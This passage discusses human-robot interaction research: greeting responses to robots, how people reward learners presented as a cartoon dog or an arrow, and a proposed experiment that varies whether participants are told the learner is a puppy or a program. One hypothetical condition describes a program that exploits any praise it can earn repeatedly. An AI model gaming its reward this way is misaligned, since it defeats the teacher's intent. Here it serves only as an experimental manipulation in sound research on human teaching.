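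People's behavior varies from one study to another. According to Clark and Fischer, 97% of the young people who met Robovie returned its greeting, compared with 78% for a robot that greeted visitors in a concert hall lobby and 40% for a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. The robots and the people also differed, so these figures don't show how much the introduction mattered, but they are reason enough not to assume that people respond to robots in general as they do to a friendly humanoid.

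Some findings about teaching don't depend on a childlike or doglike learner. Loftin and colleagues replaced the dog with an arrow and saw little change, although they still gave people buttons for reward and punishment. Ayalew and colleagues presented their household robot as something to program, and many of the mistaken programs still had a goal for each step. A cartoon dog can't be the only reason people reward individual steps, unless the people who wrote those programs were just listing goals as they would list the steps of a recipe.

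The objection is strongest against claims about what people believe. A participant who avoids giving the cartoon dog a severe shock may be playing along with the researchers' story. Her behavior would then show how she thinks one should treat a dog, but not what she thinks of the program behind it. Clark and Fischer's account makes this likely, because the description that comes with a depiction helps people decide what it depicts.

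Even the description "this program collects as much reward as it can" influences how people behave, so researchers can't avoid the problem by removing the story. They could instead vary the description while keeping the learner the same. They could tell one group that it is a puppy and another that it is a program, and also tell half of each group that it will exploit any praise it can earn repeatedly. If the puppy's teachers praised each step more, that would support the idea that people's teaching depends on the kind of learner they imagine. If all four subgroups gave the same praise, habit would be a better explanation. If people changed their praise only after learning how the program worked, they would have been using an inaccurate mental model all along.

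An experiment with a charming learner is fairly realistic for robots sold as companions. Companies give these robots names and faces, so buyers, like the participants, get a story about the robot. A warehouse worker who has to teach an unnamed arm to pack boxes gets no such story and may teach it quite differently.
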